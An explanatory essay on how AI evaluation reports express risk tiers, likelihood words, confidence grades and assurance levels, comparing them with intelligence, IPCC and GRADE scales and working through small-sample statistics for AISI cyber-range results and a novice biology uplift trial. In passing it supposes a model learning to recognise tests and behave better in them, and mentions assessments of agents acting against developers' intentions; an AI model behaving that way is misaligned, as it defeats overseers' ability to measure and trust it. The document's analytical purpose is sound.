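# Risk tiers, likelihood words and confidence grades in AI evaluation reports

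## What the categories in an AI evaluation report are

In an AI evaluation report, a developer or an outside tester describes how an AI model performed in tests and draws conclusions about the harm it could do. Most of these conclusions are expressed as categories. The author places the model in a risk tier, calls some harmful outcome "unlikely", grades the evidence, and perhaps adds how far outsiders could check the work. Officials and legislators rarely have the time or training to work from the test scores, so they base many of their decisions on the categories.

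### Tests, documents and authors

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. The evaluations relevant here mostly cover abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or making biological weapons. Testers give the model a set of tasks, score its answers and compare the score with a reference point, often the score of human novices or experts on the same tasks. The result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools or further training. If testers put too little effort into elicitation, a very capable model can get a low score.

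Safety evaluations are different, as Samadi (2026) points out in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*. They test how a system behaves when someone tries to misuse it, often with its safeguards running. A model can do very well on a dangerous task without safeguards and still be hard to misuse in the version that customers get. An author who confuses the two results will lead readers to overestimate or underestimate the danger.

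Developers publish their test results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model and also gives the risk conclusions they draw from those results. ("Model card" and "model report" often mean much the same.) The rules for drawing those conclusions are in the developer's safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe such frameworks as typically a set of if-then commitments, in which the developer adds a described protection if a model reaches a described level of ability. That level is a threshold, and a model that reaches it moves into a higher tier. By their count, twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025.

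Government institutes write evaluation reports too. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test models before release, as do independent evaluators such as METR, a research organisation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk that AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. Outside evaluators need the developer's permission to see anything that is not public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of such work.

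Samadi lists the readers of evaluation reports as researchers, regulators, journalists, business customers, campaigners, the developer's own safety committees and future auditors. "Regulator" in this field covers government testing institutes and legislators as well as agencies with enforcement powers. An engineer may read a score as a signal about the model, while a policy team reads the same score as evidence of whether a threshold has been reached, and a member of the public reads it as a statement about danger.

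### Four kinds of category

People often run together four kinds of category that answer different questions.

| Category | Question | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood word | How probable is the event or fact? | "unlikely", "very likely" |
| Confidence grade | How good is the evidence behind the judgement? | "moderate confidence" |
| Risk tier | Where does the model stand on an ordered scale of capability or danger, and which safeguards usually go with that place? | "tier 2", "High" |
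| Assurance level | How much access, time and independence did an outside assessor have? | "level 1 of 4" |

Likelihood and confidence are the easiest to confuse. If one coin has landed heads in half of ten thousand tosses, and another coin is bent and has never been tossed, a sensible person might give heads an even chance in both cases, but with high confidence for the tested coin and low confidence for the bent one. Intelligence agencies and climate scientists keep separate scales for the two. Risk science makes a similar distinction. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) treats the severity of a harm, the element of chance in whether it happens, and the gaps in the assessor's knowledge as separate things to report. For the gaps in knowledge, most of the field's current recommendations are to use broad grades such as "weak" or "strong", because nobody could list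 every source of doubt and work out how each one affects the estimate. A finer scale would probably give false precision.

Most AI tiers measure a model's ability at some dangerous task, which is narrower than risk as Bengio and colleagues define it, the probability of a harm combined with its severity. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers most often apply their decisions about acceptable risk through capability thresholds, so a model moves up a tier because of what it can do. Whether anyone comes to harm also depends on who can use the model, how well the safeguards hold, and how many people want to do damage. A developer can therefore rate a model "High" for capability and "low" for risk in the same system card without contradicting itself.

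A rule-out is a finding that a model is below a threshold. This is a stronger claim than a failure to show that the model is above it, which can result from poor testing. A developer who cannot establish a rule-out may place the model in the higher tier anyway, which is called precautionary classification. A model may therefore be in a high tier because it demonstrated an ability or because the developer could not rule that ability out, and readers need to know which before concluding much from the tier.

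Confidence grades and assurance levels both bear on how far to trust a conclusion, but a confidence grade describes a judgement, while an assurance level describes an inspection. Outside assessors with months of unrestricted access may still have low confidence in their conclusions because the available tests are poor. A developer may be justifiably confident about something no outsider has examined. Brundage and colleagues propose a four-level assurance scale for AI audits. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the top level, they could rule out serious deception by the company, though the paper concedes that nobody can do this yet.

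### One sentence with all four

The following sentence is invented, and so are the framework and the numbers that go with it below.

> We judge with moderate confidence that the model is unlikely to substantially help novices make a biological weapon. It stays in tier 2. Outside reviewers had two weeks for their review.

Suppose that under the developer's framework a tier 2 model needs ordinary safeguards, while a tier 3 model needs stronger filters and tighter security before release. An official must choose between letting the release pass, asking for more tests and pressing for a delay. In this example, "two weeks" stands in for a full assurance level, which would also cover what the reviewers could access and how independent they were.

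If the likelihood word changes from "unlikely" to "very unlikely", the tier and the safeguards stay the same and the official has less to worry about. If it changes to "likely", it no longer fits the tier, because a developer who expects the model to give novices substantial help has no obvious reason to leave it in tier 2. The official should then ask for the exact wording of the tier 3 threshold. That threshold may concern help to trained biologists, in which case the tier was never about novices.

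The report could instead say "unlikely" again, but with "low confidence" rather than "moderate confidence". Suppose "unlikely" stands for a 20% chance here, and the official would press for delay at anything above 30%. With moderate confidence, another month of testing might move the estimate to somewhere between 15% and 25%. No result in that range would change the decision, so the extra month would be of very little use. With low confidence, the same month might move the estimate down to 5% or up to 60%. For today's estimate to be 20%, the upward move must have a probability of about 27% (0.27 × 60 plus 0.73 × 5 is roughly 20). The extra tests would therefore turn a release into a delay in about one case in four.

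The probability of harm is 20% either way, so the confidence grade matters only if an official can wait or reverse the decision later. Waiting is most valuable before an irreversible step, such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download.

Changing only "tier 2" to "tier 3" changes the developer's commitments, and the official can now ask whether the stronger filters and tighter security are in place. The official has learned nothing new about biology or novices, since substantial help is still unlikely and the evidence is still middling. Someone who takes "tier 3" to mean that the model is more dangerous than last week's version may be wrong, because the developer may have classified it as a precaution or redrawn the threshold.

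The last change is to replace "two weeks" with "no access". The judgement reads the same, but it now rests only on the developer's word. That makes little difference to an official who trusts the developer, while one who doesn't has only an unchecked claim. Six months of access would not settle the matter by itself either, because the length of a review does not show whether the reviewers agreed with the developer.

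### From test score to legal duty

A category reaches a regulator in five stages: test result, tier, qualifying words, reader and legal effect. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, gives an illustrative example of how a score is first given a meaning. A tester registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level science undergraduates reach, on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill. A score of 60% or more would call for further tests, but would be only minor evidence that the model has the skill, because passing the test is probably much easier than helping in a real laboratory. Scores of 20% and 58% both fall under "strong evidence against", after which most readers will be unable to tell them apart.

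Someone then has to weigh that result with the others and assign a tier. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group decides based on reports about capabilities and safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a graded review of such policies, suggests that the company should detail the criteria the group will use. Going from the number to the tier takes judgement, which an outsider mostly cannot retrace.

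The qualifying words come next on paper, but in practice they may come earlier, since low confidence can be the reason for a higher tier. A reader then interprets the result, and a law may or may not apply to it. Bengio and colleagues report that most risk management in the industry remains voluntary, but the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 require developers to share information about risks in some cases. They also found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before release. Where no law applies, the developer writes the scale, places the model on it and acts on the placement.

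### Why reports compress, and what goes missing

No system card could reproduce the full record of how a company built, tested and reviewed a model, and readers would not want it to. For *Evaluation Cards* (2026), Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues interviewed twelve people who work with evaluation results. Every policy participant said clear takeaways were needed, since people in policy have little time to piece together technical detail. A full account of a biological weapons test could also help someone build a weapon, so McCaslin and colleagues advise developers to leave such material out, give it to an independent party such as a government institute, and publish that party's statement instead. To protect company secrets, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors give the complete report to the company's board, and in some cases to regulators, while everyone else gets a summary or a redacted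 version.

A single category can hide disagreement among results. In the system card for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, OpenAI rated persuasion "Medium". Samadi points out that, under thresholds fixed in advance, the voice results counted as low risk and the text results only "marginally" crossed into medium. Samadi worries that people will repeat the label more readily than the qualifier. This is a close reading of one document and doesn't test what readers remember, but anyone who has only the "Medium" rating cannot recover the split between voice and text.

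Published results also usually leave out some of the test conditions, so a reader can't work back from a score to what the testers did. Ghosh and colleagues collected about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models and checked whether each came with the basic settings needed to run the test again. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) and scoring rule. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. The collection covers public benchmarks of every kind, so these figures may not apply to the dangerous-capability tests behind a risk tier. Independent reporting was also more common for safety benchmarks than for general ones.

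A category alone also doesn't show when it was assigned, and developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and want each conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds. A report that nothing was found is even harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues caution that failing to find risks does not mean the risks are low, particularly when the searchers had limited access or resources. Readers also can't tell from "no concerning behaviour found" whether the search took an afternoon or a year.

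An author can fix part of this with little effort. METR's report opens with the dates of its assessment window, 16 February to 16 March 2026, and a statement that the redactions hide nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Readers still have to trust METR about the redacted material, but they know which period the findings describe.

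## Confidence scales from intelligence work, climate science and medicine

Intelligence analysts, climate scientists and medical researchers also have to give officials short judgements based on incomplete evidence, and all three fields have written rules for the words they use. People have used these rules long enough to find many of their faults.

### Intelligence work

In March 1951 US intelligence officials wrote in an estimate, NIE-29, that an attack on Yugoslavia that year by the Soviet Union or its satellite states was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped to agree the wording, recalled in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, because he and his colleagues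 had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the Board of National Estimates, who had all approved the phrase, and found that their odds ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

The phrase came up again in *NIE 29 1* (1951), a follow-up estimate, which said that new military preparations gave "added emphasis" to the earlier conclusion. A reader who had taken "serious possibility" to mean 30% might have moved to 35%, and one who had taken it to mean 65% might have moved to 70%. Both would have believed they agreed with the analysts.

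Kent's remedy was to attach numbers to a few words. For example, "almost certain" would mean 93%, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" would mean 75%, give or take about 12. He wanted analysts to keep "possible" for things they could not put odds on, and to use it without modifiers such as "serious". The agencies did not adopt his scheme. Wark's survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, showed the need for one. It found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement about other terms. In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried printing percentages in two of its main product lines, according to a CIA history.

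The National Intelligence University recounts that the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes, which turned out to be badly wrong, used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004 Congress required reviewers to check whether intelligence reports properly expressed their uncertainties or the confidence behind their judgements. ICD 203, a 2007 directive on analytic standards, then required analysts to express these properly.

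The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the US intelligence agencies. The current version of its *ICD 203* separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for the judgement. To express likelihood, an analyst estimates a probability, then picks the matching term from a seven-step table that runs from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). Each step has a second permitted term, such as "probable" for "likely". Under *ICD 203*, analysts should also explain what causes the uncertainty and, where appropriate, name the developments that would change it.

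There is no such table for confidence. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the US intelligence estimates, has published short definitions instead. High confidence generally means good information or a question that allows a solid judgement. Moderate confidence means credible information with too little corroboration, and low confidence means fragmentary or questionable information. Two analysts with the same sources could choose different grades and both be following the definitions.

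Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood term in the same sentence. The invented sentence in the previous section breaks this rule, because it joins "moderate confidence" to "unlikely". An analyst would have to split it:

> The model is unlikely to substantially help novices make a biological weapon. We have moderate confidence in this judgement because two sets of tests agree but neither involved work in a real laboratory.

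In the combined sentence, a reader can take "moderate confidence" as further weakening "unlikely", or as just another way of saying "fairly sure". The split version makes both misreadings less likely and leaves room to give a reason.

### Climate science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for governments. Hundreds of scientists write its reports, so it needs rules for stating confidence that work across many teams and kinds of evidence. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the current rules, which the IPCC also used for its sixth report.

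Groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, so the note suggests that each author write down an individual assessment before the discussion starts. The team then rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rates the agreement as low, medium or high. This gives nine combinations, from "low agreement, limited evidence" to "high agreement, robust evidence".

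When the evidence is robust and agreement is high, the team gives a confidence level or a probability. When only one of the two has the top rating, the team gives a confidence level or a probability if it can, and otherwise reports the two ratings, for example "robust evidence, medium agreement". When the evidence is limited and agreement is low, it reports only the two ratings.

Confidence has five levels: very low, low, medium, high and very high. It rises with evidence and agreement, but no fixed formula assigns a level to each combination of the two. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to reserve the two lowest levels for areas of major concern and not to interpret confidence as a probability.

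In IPCC reports, likelihood words are for findings that authors can quantify, whether from statistics, models or expert judgement. A likelihood word should normally come with high or very high confidence, which authors then don't need to state. So "likely" on its own in an IPCC report implies that the evidence is good, but readers can't assume the same of "likely" in an AI developer's report. Authors are also not supposed to write "about as likely as not" when they don't know. The untossed bent coin from the previous section would get "limited evidence" and no likelihood word.

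Every key finding also needs a traceable account, a passage in the chapter that describes the evidence and agreement behind it. The account may cover the standards of evidence the team applied, how it reconciled conflicting results and what it assumed. A reader who doubts a "high confidence" rating in the summary can check the basis for it in the chapter.

The ranges differ a good deal from those of the intelligence agencies, even where the words are the same.

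| Word | Kent (1964) | ICD 203 | IPCC (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | 95–99% | not used ("virtually certain" is 99–100%) |
| Very likely | not used | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 63–87% ("probable") | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| About even | 40–60% | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–40% ("probably not") | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | not used | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Lowest step above zero | 2–12% ("almost certainly not") | 1–5% ("almost no chance") | 0–1% ("exceptionally unlikely") |

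An intelligence analyst using ICD 203 would call a 60% chance "likely", while an IPCC author would call it "about as likely as not". At 85%, the analyst would say "very likely" and the IPCC author would say "likely". The ICD 203 ranges sit next to each other, so "likely" excludes chances above about 80%. The IPCC ranges overlap, and "likely" covers every probability from its lower limit up to certainty.

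### Medicine

Medical guideline panels mostly use GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. It grades evidence and has no table of probabilities. Its four levels of certainty describe how close the true effect of a treatment probably is to the estimated effect:

- **High:** the reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate.
- **Moderate:** the true effect is probably close, but it could be substantially different.
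- **Low:** the true effect may well be substantially different.
- **Very low:** the true effect is probably substantially different.

Reviewers grade each outcome separately, so a drug can have high-certainty evidence that it lowers blood pressure and low-certainty evidence that it prevents strokes. Randomised trials usually start at "high" and observational studies at "low". Reviewers then lower the grade for any of five reasons: flaws in how researchers ran the studies, conflicting results, evidence about patients or outcomes other than the ones in question, estimates too imprecise to be useful, and signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. A serious problem lowers the grade by one level, and a very serious one can lower it by two.

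Three things can raise a grade, mainly for observational studies: a very large effect, an effect that grows with the dose, and likely biases that would all have made the effect look smaller than it is. In the third case, the biases can hardly explain the effect.

Suppose three small trials find that a drug halves the risk of a complication. The evidence rating starts at "high". It drops to "moderate" because the estimate is compatible with anything from a large benefit to almost none, then to "low" because the patients were all under 50 and the guideline is for people over 70. Someone who disagrees with the rating can dispute a specific step, for example by arguing that age makes no difference to how this drug works. ICD 203's confidence levels and the IPCC's grid have no fixed list of steps like this, although a good traceable account can serve the same purpose.

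The list of reasons makes it easier to see where reviewers used their judgement, but two experienced reviewers can still disagree about whether a problem is "serious".

GRADE also separates the grade from the decision. A panel may strongly recommend a treatment on low-certainty evidence if the patients would otherwise die, or decline to recommend one despite high-certainty evidence because the benefit is tiny. In summaries, the standard wording is that a drug "reduces" deaths when certainty is high, "probably reduces" them when it is moderate, and "may reduce" them when it is low. This can confuse outsiders, because "probably" here grades the evidence, whereas intelligence agencies use "probable" for a likelihood of 55–80%.

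### How confidence relates to likelihood

Critics of the IPCC system, including some of its own authors, complain mainly that nobody can say exactly how confidence relates to likelihood. In interviews with fourteen people involved in two IPCC special reports of 2019, one author treated "very confident" and "very likely" as expressing about the same level of trust. Most saw likelihood as the output of a model and confidence as a judgement about whether to believe it. The interviewees also disagreed about whether a likelihood word needs a confidence level beside it. One team avoided likelihood words for its glacier projections and gave "medium confidence" because the models were simple, but one of its authors admitted that it had not done this consistently. Only two of the fourteen had worked on the IPCC's physical science reports, where likelihood words are most common, so there may be less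 confusion there.

The IPCC's fifth report assessed climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. It called a value between 1.5 and 4.5°C "likely", with high confidence, and a value above 6°C "very unlikely", with medium confidence. Readers would naturally take this to mean that scientists know less about the extreme values than about the middle ones.

The first statement gives at least a 66% chance that the value lies between 1.5 and 4.5°C, which leaves at most about a third for all values outside that range, including those above 6°C. A value above 6°C is therefore "unlikely" or less probable still. This follows by arithmetic from a high-confidence statement, so it should also have high confidence, which gives the same outcome both medium and high confidence.

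Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, counted 1,979 confidence terms and 1,212 likelihood terms in the physical science volume of the fifth report. In the summary for policymakers, 59% of the confidence terms were between low and medium, and 58% of the likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely". The strongest and weakest categories never exceeded 8% in any part of the volume. They conclude that the language is remarkably conservative, given how firmly scientists agree that humans are changing the climate.

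Part of this comes from how IPCC authors use the scale. They may state overwhelming findings as facts with no qualifier, so a count of confidence words misses the most certain findings. One certain effect can also have many uncertain causes. The summary states as fact that the climate system has gained energy since the industrial revolution, then grades ten contributing factors, only four of them with high or very high confidence. A word count therefore can't show that authors were too cautious about any particular finding, although Herrando-Pérez and colleagues also argue that fear of political attack pushes authors toward too much caution.

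Later reports used confidence terms even more. These made up 79% of the uncertainty terms in the policymakers' summary of the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, and 94% and 98.5% in the summaries of the two 2019 reports. Terms expressing low certainty were fairly common in the chapters of these reports but nearly absent from the summaries. Authors explained that space was short and that governments, which approve the summaries line by line, would ask why they should read about things scientists were unsure of. Readers of a summary therefore see a selection of the better-supported findings, so its overall tone is a poor guide to how much scientists know about the subject.

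Governments also use the scale for their own ends. *Uncertainty* (2022), a book chapter on the IPCC's calibrated language, describes the 2021 meeting that approved part of the sixth report. Saudi Arabia's delegates repeatedly objected to terms that were not on the official list and asked for quantification, which slowed the meeting and cast doubt on statements that were hard to quantify. Germany's delegates argued that established facts needed no qualifier. In one case, the IPCC authors made only a small change and kept their statement of fact about human influence on the climate. A defined scale helps authors avoid vague wording, but it also gives opponents a technical reason to challenge a statement that is sound in substance.

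### A formal repair

Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025), in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, defend a repair that they first proposed in 2018. Their main idea is to attach confidence to a statement about probability, so "above 6°C" no longer has a single level of confidence. Instead, "the chance of more than 6°C is at most 10%" and "the chance of more than 6°C is at most 33%" each have their own level. The second claim can have higher confidence on the same evidence because it is vaguer and therefore easier to support.

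The mathematics uses probability distributions, which give the odds of every possible value of a quantity. An author team could apply this mathematics as follows.

1. The team lists the distributions that it takes seriously and sorts them into tiers, with the most plausible in the first tier.
2. It forms a small set from the first tier, a larger one from the first and second tiers together, and so on. Each larger set corresponds to a higher confidence level.
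3. To grade a claim, it finds the lowest and highest probability that any distribution in a set gives to that claim. It reports this range together with the confidence level of the set.

*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* takes an example from the original proposal in which the first tier contains two distributions. One puts the chance of a climate sensitivity above 6°C at almost zero, and the other puts it at just under 10%. The team reports "very unlikely" with medium confidence. The second tier adds three more distributions. If these put the chance at 15%, 22% and 30%, the range over all five is about 0–30%, so the team can also report "unlikely" with high confidence. The two findings no longer conflict, because they are answers at two levels of caution.

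In this model, the high-confidence set contains everything in the medium-confidence set, so the high-confidence range can never be narrower than the medium-confidence one. A team that reports a chance of 0–10% with high confidence and 0–33% with medium confidence has made an error.

Officials could use the two ranges for different decisions. The proposal builds on a decision model by Hill, in which a person needs more confidence in a belief before relying on it when more is at stake. An official might use the medium-confidence range, which ends just under 10%, for a choice that is easy to reverse, but would have to allow for 30% if the choice were irreversible.

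*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* argues that the IPCC could not carry this out under either of two interpretations of the probabilities. They might be physical chances, as with a fair die, but the published distributions for climate sensitivity mostly reflect scientists' incomplete knowledge. They might instead be IPCC authors' degrees of belief after considering all the evidence, but scientists have very rarely worked out such distributions, even for climate sensitivity, which they have studied far more than most quantities. Nobody has a principled method for sorting these distributions into tiers of plausibility either.

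Bradley and colleagues replied to a comment that recommended against the proposal. They write that they never committed to one procedure for producing confidence judgements, and that IPCC authors used a version of the disputed procedure in the sixth report. Their reply answers much of the practical objection, because a team can check its findings for consistency, or give a narrow range with medium confidence and a wide one with high confidence, without drawing up a list of distributions. The sorting problem remains, because unless teams agree on how much evidence "high" requires, their judgements will still differ even if the mathematics keeps each team consistent.

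### Anthropic's "very low" and "low"

In July 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment (the model acting against its developer's intentions) as "very low" in its system card for Claude Opus 5. In September it rated the same kind of risk as "low" for Claude Opus 5.5. These ratings don't correspond to levels on any of the three established scales. The likelihood tables contain "unlikely" and "very unlikely" but not "low", and risk also includes how bad the outcome would be. In GRADE and the IPCC's confidence scale, "very low" warns that the evidence is poor, whereas in a risk rating it is meant to reassure. A developer could truthfully report a very low risk with very low confidence, and an official who remembered only "very low" would not know whether to be reassured.

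The two ratings therefore mean whatever Anthropic defines them to mean, and a reader has to look for a range or a criterion in the card or the safety framework behind it. To use a range, an official also needs to know which event it refers to, over what period, and whether it assumes that the safeguards work.

Copying a likelihood table from another field would not help much either. Suppose "very low" meant a 0.1% chance of some catastrophe and "low" meant 0.5%. Moving from "very low" to "low" would be a fivefold increase in risk, which could easily change whether a release was worth it. Both figures are "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC's scale and fall below the lowest step of the ICD 203 scale. Those tables suit questions such as whether a country will be invaded, where the difference between 30% and 60% matters most, but for rare disasters the important differences are mostly below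 1%.

GRADE's practice of giving the reason for each change would be more useful here. A rating could rise from "very low" to "low" because the new model is more capable and could do more damage, in which case stronger safeguards might bring it back down. It could also rise because the evidence has got worse, for example if the model had learned to recognise tests and behave better in them, and then the first thing to ask for would be better tests. Or the company might have widened its definition of the risk. An official who sees only the two ratings cannot tell which of these happened, and each calls for a different response.

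Kent found that his colleagues had approved the same phrase with very different odds in mind, and even a careful definition does not solve this problem. The IPCC advises people to write down their individual estimates before any discussion, which takes almost no effort, and a developer could have its staff do the same before they settle on a rating. An outside reviewer could do what Kent did afterwards and ask each person who approved the word "low" what odds they meant by it.

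## How uncertain the test results are

An author needs to know how uncertain the test results are before choosing a word such as "low". Part of the uncertainty is sampling error, which arises because testers see only a limited number of attempts. Testers can calculate it from the numbers of attempts and successes. Other errors, such as those caused by a badly built task, distort every attempt in the same way, and no calculation from the scores will reveal them.

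### Zero successes in thirty attempts

Suppose a model tries a dangerous task 30 times and fails every time. Its true success rate could be zero, but a model with a 2% success rate would also fail all 30 attempts more than half the time.

To find the highest rate that is still plausible, call the true rate p and assume that the attempts are independent. The chance of one failure is 1 − p, so the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The limit is therefore the value at which

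(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

For 30 attempts the limit is 3/30, or 10% (9.5% without the approximation). So a model that fails all 30 attempts might still have a success rate of about one in ten. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 straight failures, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. This is why very small probabilities in a risk report almost always rest on arguments as well as tests.

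How much a 10% limit matters depends on whether an attacker can retry. If a model succeeds 9.5% of the time, an attacker who makes 30 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. At a 1% success rate, 300 attempts give the same chance. If the first failure would alert the defenders, the success rate for a single attempt is a better guide.

The formula that most people learn first doesn't work when there are no successes. It estimates the standard error as the square root of p(1 − p)/n, then adds and subtracts about two standard errors from p. With no successes in 30 attempts, the observed p is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which would mean perfect certainty. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), a paper on small evaluations, cites a position paper whose title is a warning against using this kind of approximation with "Fewer Than a Few Hundred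 Datapoints". Many tests of dangerous capabilities have far fewer.

### Three of ten and six of ten

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published test results for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. In one test, the model attacked a cyber range, a simulated computer network, called "The Last Ones". A full attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

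A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that the biggest gains were in the cyber ranges and that the earlier version had managed "only" 3 of 10.

If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, the exact 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate of 7% would get three or more successes only about 2.5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 65% would get three or fewer about as often. For 6 successes in 10 attempts, the interval is 26% to 88%, so any true rate between 26% and 65% is compatible with both results.

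Fisher's exact test compares the two results directly. If both checkpoints had the same true success rate, chance would split the nine successes in 20 attempts at least as unevenly as three and six about 37% of the time. This is far above the usual 5% cut-off, so the two results do not differ significantly.

Ten attempts with each checkpoint are too few to establish whether the newer one is better or the two are equally good. Someone who began with no opinion about either success rate should now put the chance that the newer checkpoint is better at about 90%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 30% and 60%, testers would need roughly 40 to 50 attempts with each checkpoint.

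The newer checkpoint also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished it before, so this result also points towards a real improvement. The number of steps completed in each attempt would also help show whether the improvement is real, because a count of finished attacks doesn't distinguish an attempt that stalls at step 31 from one that stalls at step 2.

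For some decisions, the exact success rate hardly matters. AISI concluded in April that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access. One genuine success is enough to show that a model can do something, but a model that fails thirty times might still succeed on a later attempt. The uncertainty matters much more when comparing models or estimating how fast they are improving.

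### From the test to similar tasks

Ten attempts at one network measure how reliably a model can attack that network. Officials usually want to know about networks in general, but AISI has only two ranges, and the intervals above don't measure how well a model would do on a third.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the particular questions in a test, and "generalized accuracy" is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Suppose a model answers the same 80 of 100 questions correctly every time. Its benchmark accuracy is 80% with no sampling error. But if the 100 questions are a random sample of that wider population, the 95% interval for its generalized accuracy is about 71–87%, however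 many times the test is repeated.

Evaluators often report one accuracy number without making clear whether they mean benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the test, or generalized accuracy, which covers the wider set of similar questions. According to NIST, the usual standard error gives a valid confidence interval for generalized accuracy but one that is too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

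NIST's report also shows how to get more information from the same data with generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability at the same time. NIST applied them to the results of 22 AI models on three benchmarks. A group of AI models averaged about 83% on two sets of tasks, one with word problems about small tables and the other asking whether logical arguments were valid. The AI models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their scores varied more from one table question to another.

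For a dangerous task, that difference would matter a lot. If a model always solves 83% of the tasks and never solves the rest, retrying doesn't help, but if it has an 83% chance on every task, a second attempt raises its chance of solving the task to 97%. The method needs more assumptions than a simple average, although evaluators can check some of them.

Comparisons with humans add another source of error. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning benchmark, has 37 questions, and its human results come from a sample of five. The best estimate put GPT-5, an OpenAI model, at the 98th percentile of human performance. After allowing for the small samples and variation between runs, the 95% lower confidence bound was the 86th percentile. The human sample contributed about as much uncertainty as the questions.

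Sampling error can also make the interval around a score span a threshold. In the laboratory-troubleshooting example from the first section, a score below 60% counted as strong evidence that a model lacked expert-level skill. If the test had 50 questions and the model answered 29 correctly, it would score 58%, with a 95% interval of about 43–72%.

### A trial with two accurate summaries

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They worked on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known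 genetic sequence.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One had the internet but no AI models, and the other had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Hong and colleagues chose completion of three core tasks as the main outcome before the trial began. Four of the 77 people with AI access (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI access could have cut the success rate to about a quarter of what it was without AI, or raised it to more than two and a half times that rate.

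The one-sided P-value was 0.759, meaning that if AI access made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about 76% of the time. The test cannot give the probability that AI does not help, though readers sometimes misread the P-value as that probability.

Too few people finished for this comparison to reveal much. Hong and colleagues planned the trial's size by assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Given the rate they saw without AI, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

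They then used the results of all five tasks in an analysis that they had not planned in advance. Their model allows for differences in difficulty between tasks and in skill between people. For a typical task of this kind, it estimates that AI access multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit happens to be the same as for the main outcome.)

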